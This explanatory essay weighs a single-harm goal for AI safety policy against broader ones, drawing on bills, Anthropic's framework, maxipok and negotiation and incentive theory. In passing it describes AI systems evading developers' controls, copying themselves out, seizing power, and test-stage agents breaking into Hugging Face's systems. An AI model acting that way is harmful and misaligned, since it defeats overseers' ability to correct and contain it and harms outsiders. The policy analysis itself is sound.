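# Choosing the main goal of AI safety policy: one harm or several

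## What a policy objective for AI is, and which ones are proposed

AI safety policy consists of the laws, treaties, standards and company commitments that governments and developers use to try to limit the harm AI systems do. Much of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. A few companies train these models on very large numbers of specialised chips. Compute is the processing power used to train or run a model. Engineers often count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

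People in the field do not agree on what AI safety policy is for. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a paper on how the field defines itself, collects conflicting definitions. Ahmed and colleagues describe AI safety practitioners as people who want to prevent catastrophic long-term events. Wikipedia's much broader definition covers accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, with existential risk as a particular concern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the main scientific assessment, does not settle the matter either. Its panel of experts, nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, endorses no particular policy.

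Loss of control is the danger raised most often in this debate. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it when it acts in unwanted ways. Loss of control can be active, where the system's behaviour undermines the people in charge of it, or passive, where people lose control without any such behaviour. The likelihood of either is disputed. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds the scenarios only weakly plausible, but advises policymakers to treat that finding as "a monitoring baseline, not a risk ceiling".

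### Objective, instrument and trigger

Arguments about AI policy often confuse the outcome with the means. A policy objective is the outcome a policy is meant to achieve, such as "no mass deaths from AI-designed germs". An instrument is a measure that serves the objective, such as a test, a licence, a ban or a rule on who pays for damage. A trigger is the condition that brings an instrument into effect.

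Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, keeps objective, instruments and trigger reasonably distinct in its *Advanced AI Framework*, a proposal written mainly for the US federal government. The objective is to prevent catastrophic harm, with a focus on four risk categories: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development. The instruments include tests by the developer, a risk report every six months, an independent evaluator, a security programme, and notice to a government agency within 15 days of discovering a serious incident. The trigger is the developer's size and doesn't refer to any harm. The duties apply to a developer if its models take more than 10²⁵ FLOP (ten million billion billion operations) to train and it either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

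In one of the enforcement options that Anthropic sketches, the agency could seek fines or a halt to further deployments after any of four faults: the deployed models pose a significant risk of catastrophe, reports are missing, an evaluator is unqualified or has a stake in the result, or an evaluator got too little time or access. Only the first is about catastrophe itself, so a regime meant to prevent mass death could act over an unpublished document. This makes some sense, because an official can see whether a document exists.

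The threshold that triggers a policy reveals very little by itself about the policy's objective. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, uses almost the same threshold as Anthropic. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version generally applies to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Developers over Anthropic's threshold would face tests, reports and outside scrutiny, while those over the bill's threshold would have to stop training, modifying or fine-tuning covered systems, and could not deploy unreleased ones, until a new federal department is fully staffed and has its safety rules in place.

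One harm may also need many policy instruments, as with a biological weapon built with an AI model's help. Anthropic proposes that developers test models for this capability before release, and that governments build up disease surveillance and stockpiles in case the tests fail. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, relies on strict liability, under which the developer pays for the damage whether or not anyone can show that it was careless. These measures work at different moments, and none replaces the others. Damages paid after a pandemic would do little to remedy it, though the prospect of paying them might change what a company does beforehand.

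One policy can also serve several objectives. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional machinery to monitor frontier AI development worldwide and halt it on demand. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards human extinction as the likely default result of superhuman AI. Preventing extinction is their main reason for wanting the switch, but they argue that it would also help against terrorism and geopolitical instability. In their ratings, which are their own judgements, the Off Switch followed by a halt leaves a low risk of loss of control, misuse and war between great powers, and a moderate risk of permanent authoritarian rule. Someone who rejects the extinction argument could want the same switch to guard against terrorism, and two governments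 could agree to it without agreeing on its purpose.

A "multi-part regime" is a set of rules that covers several harms, uses several instruments, or both. A law with one objective and ten instruments is multi-part only in its instruments, so an argument against bundling several harms together does not apply to it.

### A single-harm goal, word by word

A single-harm goal names one kind of harm to prevent and leaves other harms to other policies. A fairly strict example is to *prevent rapid, large-scale loss of life from a loose system*. A loose system is an AI system that acts outside its operators' direction and that they cannot promptly stop. None of the campaigns or bills described in this section uses that wording.

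The closest published proposal to the example goal is *Keep the Coalition Large*, an essay on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligence. The essay proposes that people who worry about AI art, deepfakes or robotic weapons campaign on those issues separately, and bundle nothing with the effort to prevent rogue superintelligence. The example goal separates issues in the same way, but the essay is about the end of humanity, while the goal would also cover a disaster that most people survive.

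The goal includes the word "rapid" because some disasters happen too fast for people to stop them. In the flash crash of 2010, trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of society-wide risks from AI, uses the crash as an example of harm for which nobody in particular is responsible, and notes that people could step in afterwards and reverse it. A disaster that killed people could not be reversed. But "rapid" has no numerical threshold, and defining it as "faster than the authorities can respond" would make the threshold depend on how good a country's authorities are.

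Two negotiators could both accept the phrase "large-scale" and have quite different events in mind. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a Politico report of October 2026, describes a draft bill that Anthropic has been showing to members of Congress. The bill would let the government block a model over an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Campaigners against extinction want to prevent the deaths of all eight billion people, which is 160 million times the bill's threshold of 50.

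"Loss of life" seems to be the clearest part of the wording, because deaths can be counted. But it excludes an attack that maims thousands of people or ruins a payments system without killing anyone. Such an attack would count under Anthropic's framework, which covers "significant death, injury, or damage".

The remaining term, "loose", contains two tests. The system must be acting outside its operators' direction, and the operators must be unable to stop it promptly. Passive loss of control fails the first test, because people who gradually hand their decisions to software are still formally directing it. Malicious release is harder to classify. The *International AI Safety Report* allows for systems that undermine human control because somebody designed or instructed them to, and such a system at first follows instructions. Whether it later becomes loose depends on whether the person who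 released it could still stop it.

The table applies the wording to four cases.

| Case | Rapid? | Large-scale loss of life? | Loose? | Inside the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person uses AI to make a pathogen and releases it | Probably | Possibly | No, the system did what its user asked | No |
| A loose system destroys a bank's records and nobody dies | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Many people die over decades as institutions slowly decay | No | Yes | Doubtful, as no one system has escaped | No |
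| A loose system shuts down hospitals | Yes | Depends on how many patients die, and over what period | Yes | Only if enough patients die, or probably would |

The pathogen is the hardest exclusion to justify, because it could kill more people than anything else in the table. It also comes first on Anthropic's list, and the Future of Life Institute gives it as an example of frontier AI going wrong at scale. A defender of the narrow goal can reply that biological weapons need their own policy, aimed at laboratories and DNA suppliers as well as AI companies. That is reasonable, but the exclusion also depends on who counts as the operator. If a user persuades a model to bypass its safeguards, the model is acting outside the developer's direction but within the user's. Anyone drafting this goal as law would have to specify whose direction counts.

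The bank example comes from Common Dreams' *If the AI Executives Are Driving Drunk*, an opinion piece that argues for civil and criminal liability and imagines an AI system wrecking a bank's records and backups beyond repair. It guesses that such disasters are millions or even billions of times likelier than extinction. The same system with the same hacking skill could attack either the bank or the hospitals, so whether a case falls inside the goal may depend only on whose servers the system reached. An evaluator who tests the model before release would see the same capability in both cases, so tests that serve the narrow goal would also protect banks, even if the objective leaves them out.

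*TASRA* gives the fullest description of slow decay in a story called "The Production Web". Companies automate their management because firms that refuse fall behind. The automated firms come to trade mainly with each other, and auditors can no longer follow what they do. By the time people see that the firms are using up farmland and drinking water, everyone depends on them too much to switch them off. The story is fiction and isn't evidence of how likely this is, but it describes a route to mass death in which no operator loses control of a particular system and there is no particular day on which to sound an alarm. Supporters of a policy built around "rapid" and "loose" should say openly that it would miss this route.

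### The other candidates

Preventing extinction is the best-known rival objective, and it was endorsed in a famous one-sentence statement as early as 2023. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti treats it as the only objective and a worldwide ban on superintelligence as the only adequate way to achieve it. Barnett and Scher also have "extinction" in their title, but the catastrophes they want to prevent include a stable global dictatorship, which humanity could survive.

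An activity ban forbids something that people do, such as training above a given size, instead of naming a harm. Strictly speaking, it is a policy instrument, but its supporters campaign for it as if it were an objective. The Sanders and Casar bill is the leading American case, and ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) lists its parts as a ban on superintelligence, a pause on advanced systems and a new department. The bill's definition of superintelligence still depends partly on harm, because an AI qualifies if it surpasses human abilities across most fields *or* if it can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. An inspector can measure the size of a training run, but experts disagree about whether the resulting system could disempower humanity.

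A short list of catastrophic risks is a middle option, and Anthropic's list of four categories is an example. One of the four, automated research, is included because it could speed up or worsen the other three, so it is closer to a warning sign than to a harm. According to CNA, the draft bill includes only three risks that could justify blocking a model: a biological weapon, a cyberattack, and a model evading its developer's controls.

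The broadest proposed objective also covers rights, jobs and consumer harm. *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, a legal scholar's essay in Homeland Security News Wire, proposes starting from the interests that AI can threaten, including privacy, autonomy, equality and safety, and deriving duties from them. It opens with two cases that the single-harm goal does not cover, the attack by OpenAI's models on the company Hugging Face and a lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had used a chatbot heavily. Political pressure may also favour a broader objective. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for laws on data centres, workers' welfare and civil rights as well as on frontier models.

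Some people on this side accept that the catastrophic risks are real and dispute only their priority. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) argued that scarce time and money should go to more urgent harms first, partly because AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research. That premise has not lasted, since Anthropic listed automated research as a near-term risk eleven months later. The argument about scarce resources doesn't depend on that premise.

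### Agreement and verification

Laws need a legislative majority and treaties need signatures, so it matters which goals the parties can agree on. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on building compliance checks into AI chips, calls the "safety" of models a nebulous concept and sees relatively more international consensus that a loss-of-control event is an outcome to avoid. That consensus favours a narrow goal, but even close allies have different priorities. South Korea's AI Safety Institute has loss of control within its mandate, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, concentrates on risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

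The parties must also be able to verify that the others are keeping their commitments. Nobody can inspect a catastrophe that has not happened, so inspectors have to check a measurable proxy for the harm, such as compute or a test result. The goals that name a harm most exactly, like the one about loose systems, may therefore be the furthest from anything an inspector can measure. A cap on training runs is easier to inspect but harder to justify to a government that doubts the danger. The goals the parties can agree on may not be the ones they can verify.

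## Theoretical arguments for one goal and for several

### The case for a single priority

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for a single priority in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He proposed that people who want to do good impartially should follow a rule of thumb called "maxipok" and maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is either the early extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential.

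The argument depends on how many people could live in the future. If Earth can support a billion people at a time for a billion years, and each lives for a century, 10¹⁶ people could live. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation (the number of lives multiplied by the change in probability), a benefit that almost no other cause can match.

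MacAskill and Assadi, in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), agree that the long-term future matters enormously but reject maxipok. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the average value of the future if we do avoid it. The subscript 0 stands for doing nothing special and 1 for taking some action. The gain from the action is

(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

They call the first term "existential impact" and the second "trajectory impact", which is the improvement in the future if humanity survives. Anyone who follows maxipok considers only existential impact.

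Their example is a world in which terrorists have a 1% chance of killing everyone with advanced bioweapons this century. A strong world government would cut the chance to zero, but it would also lock in authoritarian control and permanently make the future 5% less valuable. If K₀ is 100 and there are no other existential risks, the existential impact is 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the trajectory impact is 95 − 100 = −5. The net effect is a loss of 4 points, but someone following maxipok would still choose the world government. AI policymakers face similar choices, since a worldwide power to halt AI development would also concentrate authority. Barnett and Scher, who want such a power, see a moderate risk of permanent authoritarian rule even after a successful halt.

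Trajectory impact would hardly matter if nearly every possible future were either superb or close to worthless. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy and consider three arguments for it:

- Any decent civilisation might converge on the best way to live. They reply that an immortal dictator could work out what is right and not care.
- Value might have a ceiling that most good futures come close to. They reply that badness doesn't seem to have a floor, so terrible futures could still differ greatly from one another.
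- The best use of resources might be so much better than the rest that only a future devoted to it counts. They are agnostic about this, but note that groups with different values could divide up space, and the total could then land anywhere between worthless and excellent.

A forum post, *Against Maxipok*, makes the same case. One commenter objected much more strongly to the post's framing than to the article's, because the article is clear that it replaces the original maxipok with a more precise version. The commenter also suggested that most ways of locking in a bad future would leave it less than 10% as good as it could have been, and so would count as existential catastrophes. That may well be enough to defend maxipok, but it makes the rule much less useful as a simple policy objective, because a government that followed it would have to worry about dictatorship, bad values and the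 ownership of space as well as extinction.

Maxipok also gives little support to the goal of preventing a loose system from rapidly killing large numbers of people. Humanity would recover from a loose system that killed ten million people, so under maxipok those deaths matter mainly if they make an existential catastrophe more likely. A superintelligent AI that seized power and conserved humans the way we conserve giant pandas could cause an existential catastrophe without killing many people.

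Estimates of "p(doom)", the probability of an AI catastrophe, vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton says 10–20%, Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said 10–25%, and the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%. Yann LeCun thinks any figure is a wild guess, but considers an AI catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, writing in Noema in 2023, compare the extinction argument to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite punishment makes belief in God rational however unlikely it is that God exists. Bostrom's stakes are finite, but with 10¹⁶ lives at stake, the expected loss can be enormous at almost any small probability. The comparison is much weaker for someone who accepts Hinton's figure. A 10% chance of killing all eight billion people alive today means 800 million expected deaths,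 and a government can act on that without a theory about future generations.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that governments should use these figures at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, which they reposted in autumn 2026, they argue that no validated method produces them. They also argue that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a serious problem for a policy justified only by a probability of extinction, but less of one for a policy that people support for several different reasons.

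### Agreement without shared reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) described in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* how people in legal disputes agree on a result and a low-level explanation for it while disagreeing about first principles. If they get stuck on an abstraction, they move to something more particular. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a standard example. The philosopher Jacques Maritain told a story in which its supporters, despite violently opposed ideologies, said they agreed on the rights as long as nobody asked them why.

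A plainly stated target for AI policy could work in the same way. A campaigner who fears extinction, a general who wants weapons that obey orders and an insurer worried about claims could all support preventing mass deaths from AI systems that are out of human control, even if they disagreed about how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe.

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea of incompletely theorized agreements to AI policy in 2021. They thought such agreements were suitable when the underlying dispute looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent. They worried about a split between people who work on present harms, such as biased algorithms, and people who work on the dangers of much more advanced AI. If the two camps quarrelled in public, policymakers might see them as rival interest groups and ignore both.

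Stix and Maas use historical evidence. Nanotechnology researchers had a bitter public dispute in 2003 and may have lost a chance to shape policy as a result, while biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 set shared standards for work on recombinant DNA. Scientists who opposed missile defence kept to concrete policy goals and helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. These cases were picked to illustrate the argument and differed in many other ways, so they don't show how much unity contributed. Stix and Maas wanted the two camps to cooperate on whatever policies both had reason to support, possibly many, and did not argue for a single goal.

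*Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007) separates agreements on abstract formulas, such as "freedom of speech", from agreements on particular practices. A single-harm goal such as "prevent large-scale loss of life from a loose system" is closer to a formula. People can accept it and still disagree about which cases it covers. Axios found a similar disagreement over "doom", which means extinction to some people and the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society to others. Formulas like this are useful in constitutions because courts spend the following decades working out what they mean, but an AI treaty might have no such court.

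Sunstein advises people who can't agree on an abstraction to turn to particulars, which favours agreeing on measures over agreeing on a goal. Richards and colleagues, for example, reject extinction from AI as a global priority, but they expect nearly everyone to agree that autonomous AI systems should stay out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons. Someone who thinks p(doom) is 90% can support that measure too.

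Coalition members who support a law without agreeing on the reasons for it have little to guide them when circumstances change. Suppose developers make their systems reliable enough that insurers will cover them cheaply. An insurer in the coalition would now think the problem is solved, while a campaigner would think reliable systems are a step towards more dangerous ones. The coalition may then be unable to amend the law it helped pass.

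### When extra clauses help and when they block

Sometimes the parties know what they want but want different things. James Sebenius's "Negotiation Arithmetic" (1983) examines how adding or removing issues affects such negotiations. Issue linkage means negotiating several issues together so that a party can offset a loss on one with a gain on another.

Imagine two countries negotiating over AI. Country A builds few AI systems and is afraid of other people's, while country B builds many. They discuss three clauses:

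- **Inspection:** B admits foreign inspectors to its data centres.
- **Market access:** A opens its market to B's systems once they have passed inspection.
- **Immunity:** A gives up its right to sue B's companies for damage their systems do.

The numbers below are only an illustration. Zero means no agreement, and each country accepts any package that leaves it above zero.

| Package | Value to A | Value to B | Result |
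|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection alone | +3 | −1 | B refuses |
| Market access alone | −1 | +3 | A refuses |
| Inspection and market access | +2 | +2 | Both accept |
| Inspection, market access and immunity | −2 | +3 | A refuses |

Inspection and market access each produce a total gain of 2 points, but each leaves one country worse off. If the two issues are linked, each country can accept a small loss on one in exchange for a larger gain on the other. Negotiating over inspection alone would be simpler but would produce no agreement.

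The immunity clause lowers A's score by 4 points and raises B's by only 1, so it reduces their combined score by 3. B could in principle compensate A for accepting it. The three clauses together are still worth +1 in total, and a transfer of 2.5 points from B to A would leave each country with +0.5. But both do better without the clause, because each then gets +2.

A party can also accept a package that includes some clauses it dislikes. A gains 2 points from the linked deal, so it would still accept if an extra clause took away 1 point. It would refuse if B then added another that took away 1.5. The negotiators may find it hard to say which clause made the deal fail, because A would have accepted either one alone.

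Some clauses don't need linking. Suppose the countries could also promise to help each other shut down loose systems, and this was worth +1 to each. Both would agree to the promise by itself. If B insisted on tying it to immunity, A's total would be −3, so A would refuse and both countries would lose the +1.

The case for a single-harm goal depends heavily on how its burdens are divided among countries. If governments fear loose systems about equally and prevention requires little sacrifice, the goal resembles the promise to help with shutdowns, and *Keep the Coalition Large* is right that campaigners should not combine it with other goals. But if prevention requires the leading country to give up its lead while the others give up very little, the goal resembles inspection, and the leading country will want something in return. Negotiators have narrowed some treaties and widened others, and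 this reasoning allows for either.

The table assumes that both countries keep their promises. Suppose B has to admit the inspectors now, while A has to open its market next year. If B thinks A will do so with probability q, the deal is worth 3q − 1 to B, and B should refuse if q is below one third. Linkage therefore needs more trust than a clause that benefits both sides immediately. Inspectors might supply that trust more easily for a ban than for complicated rules. This is relevant to the AI researcher David Krueger's claim that stopping AI development is easier than regulating it.

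Legislatures are different because a bill needs only a majority to pass. Adding a clause that repels some legislators doesn't hurt the bill's chances if it attracts a larger number, but the clause can still sink the bill if a president can veto it or the rules require a supermajority.

### How many instruments a government needs

In *On the Theory of Economic Policy* (1952), the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen showed that a government needs at least as many independent instruments as it has independent targets. The result applies when the government wants to hit an exact value for each target, such as employment or the balance of trade, and each target responds linearly to each instrument. Each target then gives one equation, and each instrument is one unknown. If there are more independent equations than unknowns, there is generally no solution.

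Suppose that each unit of testing before release lowers an index of loss-of-control risk by 2 points and an index of harm to children who use chatbots by 1 point, and that the government wants to lower each index by 10 points. Five units of testing would meet the target for loss of control but get only halfway to the target for harm to children. Ten units would meet the target for children, but they would cost twice as much and lower the loss-of-control index by 10 points more than the government wants. If the government can also require age checks, which lower the harm to children by 1 point per unit and don't affect loss of control, then five units of testing and five of age checks would meet both targets exactly.

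Tinbergen's rule is an argument against expecting one policy instrument to meet several targets, though people sometimes take it as an argument for broad AI laws. It doesn't determine how many targets a government should have, or whether the same law should cover them. A parliament could follow the rule and still pass one act about AI systems that escape human control and another about chatbots. The rule also applies only to independent targets. Barnett and Scher's Off Switch might help against both terrorism and extinction, because halting frontier development would affect both.

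The rule is even weaker when the targets are upper limits on harm. Governments that want to prevent a harm usually want to keep it below some level, and any further fall is acceptable. One drastic instrument can therefore meet any number of these limits at once. A complete and effective ban on AI would prevent loss of control over AI systems, suicides linked to chatbots, and AI-assisted bioweapons. It fails only when the government adds another target, such as keeping AI's medical and economic benefits, which most governments want to do.

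Uncertainty is a separate reason to use several instruments. The economist William Brainard showed in 1967 that a government unsure how well its instruments work should generally use several of them even for a single target, much as an investor spreads money over several shares. The same reasoning supports Anthropic's pairing of model tests with disease surveillance.

### When companies work to the test

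*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, is the classic analysis of measured targets. An employer wants a worker to do two tasks but can measure the results of only one. In the simplest version, the worker cares about how much total effort he makes, not which task it goes into. If an hour on the measured task pays even slightly more than an hour on the other, he spends every hour on the measured task. An employer who needs both tasks done therefore has to reward them equally. Because the employer can't pay for results it can't measure, that may mean paying a fixed salary with no bonus, provided the worker will willingly do some of each task without one. The usual example is a teacher who gets a bonus for test scores and stops teaching anything the tests don't cover.

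A law with heavy fines for failing a loss-of-control test would put an AI company in the teacher's position. Staff who might have looked into misuse, or into dangers that nobody has written a test for yet, would instead work on passing the loss-of-control test. This would happen even if the government cared only about loss of control, because the test can capture only part of that risk.

Adding more goals doesn't remove the problem. If a company has ten duties and inspectors can easily check only nine, it has a strong incentive to neglect the tenth. Holmström and Milgrom's solution may favour narrow policies. They found that an employer often does better by grouping tasks according to how easily they can be measured, giving the measurable tasks to one worker with strong incentives and the others to a second worker with weak ones. For AI, one agency could enforce a strict, measurable rule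 about loose systems while another used broad judgement on harms that are hard to measure. This arrangement is fairly close to a single-harm goal that leaves other harms to other policies.

The result also changes when work on one task helps with the other. Better security at a data centre makes it harder for thieves to steal a model and for a model to copy itself out. A fine for weak security would improve protection against both, even if inspectors were thinking only of thieves.

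Governments also have limited attention. Richards and colleagues argue that because governments pass only so many laws a year, rules written to prevent extinction could get in the way of other work. Limits on publishing models openly might help to contain an autonomous AI, but they could also reduce transparency and protect monopolies. Researchers who have to fill in questionnaires about existential risk might spend less time checking whether their results are reproducible. These are plausible guesses, but the essay has no measurements of either effect. Limited attention is also a problem for long lists of goals, because a small agency responsible for bias, jobs, privacy, cyberattacks and pathogens could easily handle all of them badly.

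### Risks that feed one another

Dan Hendrycks and co-authors argued in 2023 that AI harms are connected, whereas the arguments so far treat them as separate items that a government can include or leave out. In one of their examples, competition leads a company to spend less on information security, somebody leaks or steals one of its models, and the model reaches a person who wants to do serious harm. In another, a hurried research team mistakes a general improvement in capability for progress on safety. The team releases a more powerful system with less time to learn how to control it, and people lose control of it. AI-powered weapons would make that loss of control deadlier.

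They draw similar links from harms that are already happening. AI manipulation could weaken democracy and make a permanent totalitarian regime more likely, and AI cyberattacks could make war more likely. They also worry that a society that ignores smaller harms will get used to them and drift into danger. They conclude that people who want to prevent existential catastrophe shouldn't focus only on it.

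They are probably right about many of these links, but a government can't tell from the links alone where to intervene. Suppose a disaster requires a leak, a malicious buyer and a working weapon. If its probability is the product of the probabilities of these steps, halving any one of them halves the probability of the disaster. A government should choose whichever step is easiest to block, which could be the last one. The argument is much stronger when one cause contributes to many different disasters. Racing between companies appears in several of the examples, so slowing the race would reduce several risks at once.

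A government could accept these connections and still keep a single goal. It might act on information security, competition and weapons solely to prevent mass deaths. The connections are therefore mainly a reason to use a wide range of policy instruments. The argument for several goals is that losing democracy would be terrible even if it never led to extinction.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts "decisive" risk, in which an abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI ends or ruins humanity, with "accumulative" risk. In the accumulative case, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and the loss of trust interact and gradually weaken society. Eventually a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

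For example, a hypothetical society can withstand shocks of up to size 10, but its capacity falls by 1 each year as institutions decay. A cyberattack of size 6 does no lasting damage in the first year or two. After five years capacity is down to 5, and the same attack causes a collapse. Investigators might conclude that better cybersecurity was the answer, although five years of decay had contributed as much as the attack.

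The goal about loose systems could cover the attack, but it would miss this decay, as it misses the one in "The Production Web". *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists sudden and gradual loss of control separately among six catastrophic risks, and sets out the steps from hazard to harm for each. Separating them seems sensible, since a rule about shutting systems down would do little for a country whose institutions have been decaying for years.

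Nobody knows how to measure society's remaining capacity or where the point of collapse lies, and almost any AI harm might use up some of that capacity. Kasirzadeh's argument about accumulative risk therefore gives legislators a reason to care about everything from deepfakes to unemployment, but they need some other way to decide which to deal with first.

### A broader mandate, or concrete pathways

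*From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) argues that AI safety should become another branch of safety engineering, like aviation safety or drug safety. Kasirzadeh and Balint Gyevnar reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023. Only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two thirds proposed or tested concrete ways to reduce a risk. The review is evidence against the idea that AI safety research is only about doomsday. It is weaker evidence about policy, because what researchers publish depends on what they can study and get past reviewers, and because the papers predate the most capable systems of 2026.

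She expects the broader approach to let legislators target failures that people can observe, without first having to judge scenarios about superintelligence. It would also make coalitions easier to build by recognising the expertise of security specialists and safety engineers, and Narayanan and Kapoor call for a "big tent" safety movement with the same hope. She also thinks people who will never agree on the probability of extinction can still agree that financial models should resist manipulation and that self-driving cars should obey speed limits, an argument that uses Sunstein's idea of agreement on particulars to support breadth.

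Kasirzadeh expects measurable standards to reduce "compliance theatre", because companies would have to meet them instead of making vague pledges about preventing doomsday. Such standards do make empty pledges harder, but by Holmström and Milgrom's argument they also encourage companies to do well on the measurement, so some compliance theatre may continue in a more technical form.

She answers two objections herself. One is that fixes for today's systems won't scale to superintelligence. She replies that safety engineering has always been incremental, and that early aircraft inspections grew into today's strict airworthiness rules through decades of learning from failures. But the aviation industry survived its crashes and could learn from them. People who fear extinction think the worst AI failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it, and we can't tell from the history of aviation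 whether they are right. The analogy works much better for failures that people can recover from.

The other objection is that talk of extinction focuses attention and funding. Kasirzadeh accepts that focus has value but argues that it becomes counterproductive when it crowds out other research or damages public trust. She adds that visible short-term benefits could build support for long-term work. Her proposals include a confidential database of near misses, modelled on the one in aviation, and expert bodies that would audit models and try to replicate companies' claims. Someone concerned only about AI systems escaping human control would also have good reason to want both.

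Some sceptics reject extinction as a target without wanting to cover every harm. Two long-standing critics of environmental alarmism argue in Breakthrough Journal (November 2026) that policymakers should examine the actual pathways to catastrophe. They use a 2025 RAND study to show the problem with making extinction the standard. RAND ruled out nuclear war as a route to extinction because the world has too few usable warheads, even though such a war could kill hundreds of millions or perhaps billions of people. A government that cared only about extinction could find that reassuring. A harm threshold well below extinction avoids this problem.

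They also say that "misalignment", the idea that an AI system's actions depart from what people want, is incoherent. In their view, people apply the word both when a model obeys a request for a bioweapon and when it disobeys by hacking a website to find an answer. They have a point about inconsistent usage, but it barely weakens the case for a goal about loose systems, because investigators can try to establish whether a system was loose without deciding what humanity wants or whether the system is conscious.

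The argument for playing down incidents that happened during tests is weaker. Breakthrough Journal compares these incidents to test flights, which push a prototype to its limits, and notes that every high-profile incident has involved models in training or testing. But in the Hugging Face case, the agents broke into another company's systems, so tests can harm outsiders even if the model is never released.

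In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as a "normal technology" whose effects will spread over decades, and they think its risks come far more from deployment than from development. They want policymakers to make society resilient to catastrophic risks and to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in its own right. They also warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be normal, for example by increasing inequality. Resilience would have helped Hugging Face, but the models that attacked it were still under test. Development can therefore harm outsiders too, and a policy that applies only after deployment would come too late for some harms.

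Richards and colleagues apply the pathway approach to extinction. A rogue AI that wanted to do without people would need either automated mines, power plants, chip factories and shipping, or control of weapons of mass destruction. Each of these is a checkpoint, a visible development that would give people warning and time to respond. A government could list these checkpoints and monitor them. They are useful only if somebody watches them and is willing to stop a profitable project when one is reached, and a company that has just automated its chip factory will probably regard that as a success.

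People who fear superintelligence have a deeper objection to lists of pathways, which is that a system much more intelligent than its designers might find a route nobody had listed. They would therefore rather restrict the system's capabilities, or forbid building it, than guard each route separately. The sceptics can answer that a government cannot test for an unknown route or tell when it has done enough. Which argument is stronger depends largely on how capable one expects AI systems to become. A good list will cover most of the danger if systems mostly repeat what human attackers already do, but it will cover less as systems start to invent their own methods.

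## Technical studies of which goals can be verified

Inspectors have to check a proxy for any harm that hasn't happened yet, and some proxies are much better than others. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, judges such proxies by two standards from the social sciences. A measurement is reliable if different people who make it get the same result, and valid if it measures what they meant to measure. Criminologists who use a criminal record to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend can later check that proxy by counting how many prisoners do, but nobody can check a proxy for human extinction that way.

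Kasirzadeh applied these standards to version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, under which the company tests its models as they grow and takes stricter precautions with the more capable ones. Under the policy, Anthropic assessed models one at a time, although several models that each pass could be dangerous in combination. The policy counted only devastation that a model caused directly, which would leave out a war that grew out of an AI arms race. It also gave no rigorous reason for its threshold of deaths and damage, so a company could argue for a higher one and move its model into a lower risk class. An inspector could have confirmed that Anthropic followed every step and still not known whether the model was safe.

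### What a clean test result shows

Testing the model is the obvious proxy, but for rare harms the number of tests becomes enormous. Suppose an evaluator runs a model through n independent trials and sees no dangerous failure. If the true chance of failure in each trial is p, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the evaluator can reject any p that would make such a clean result less than 5% likely. The largest p that survives is the solution of

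(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

When p is small, taking logarithms gives np ≈ 3, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

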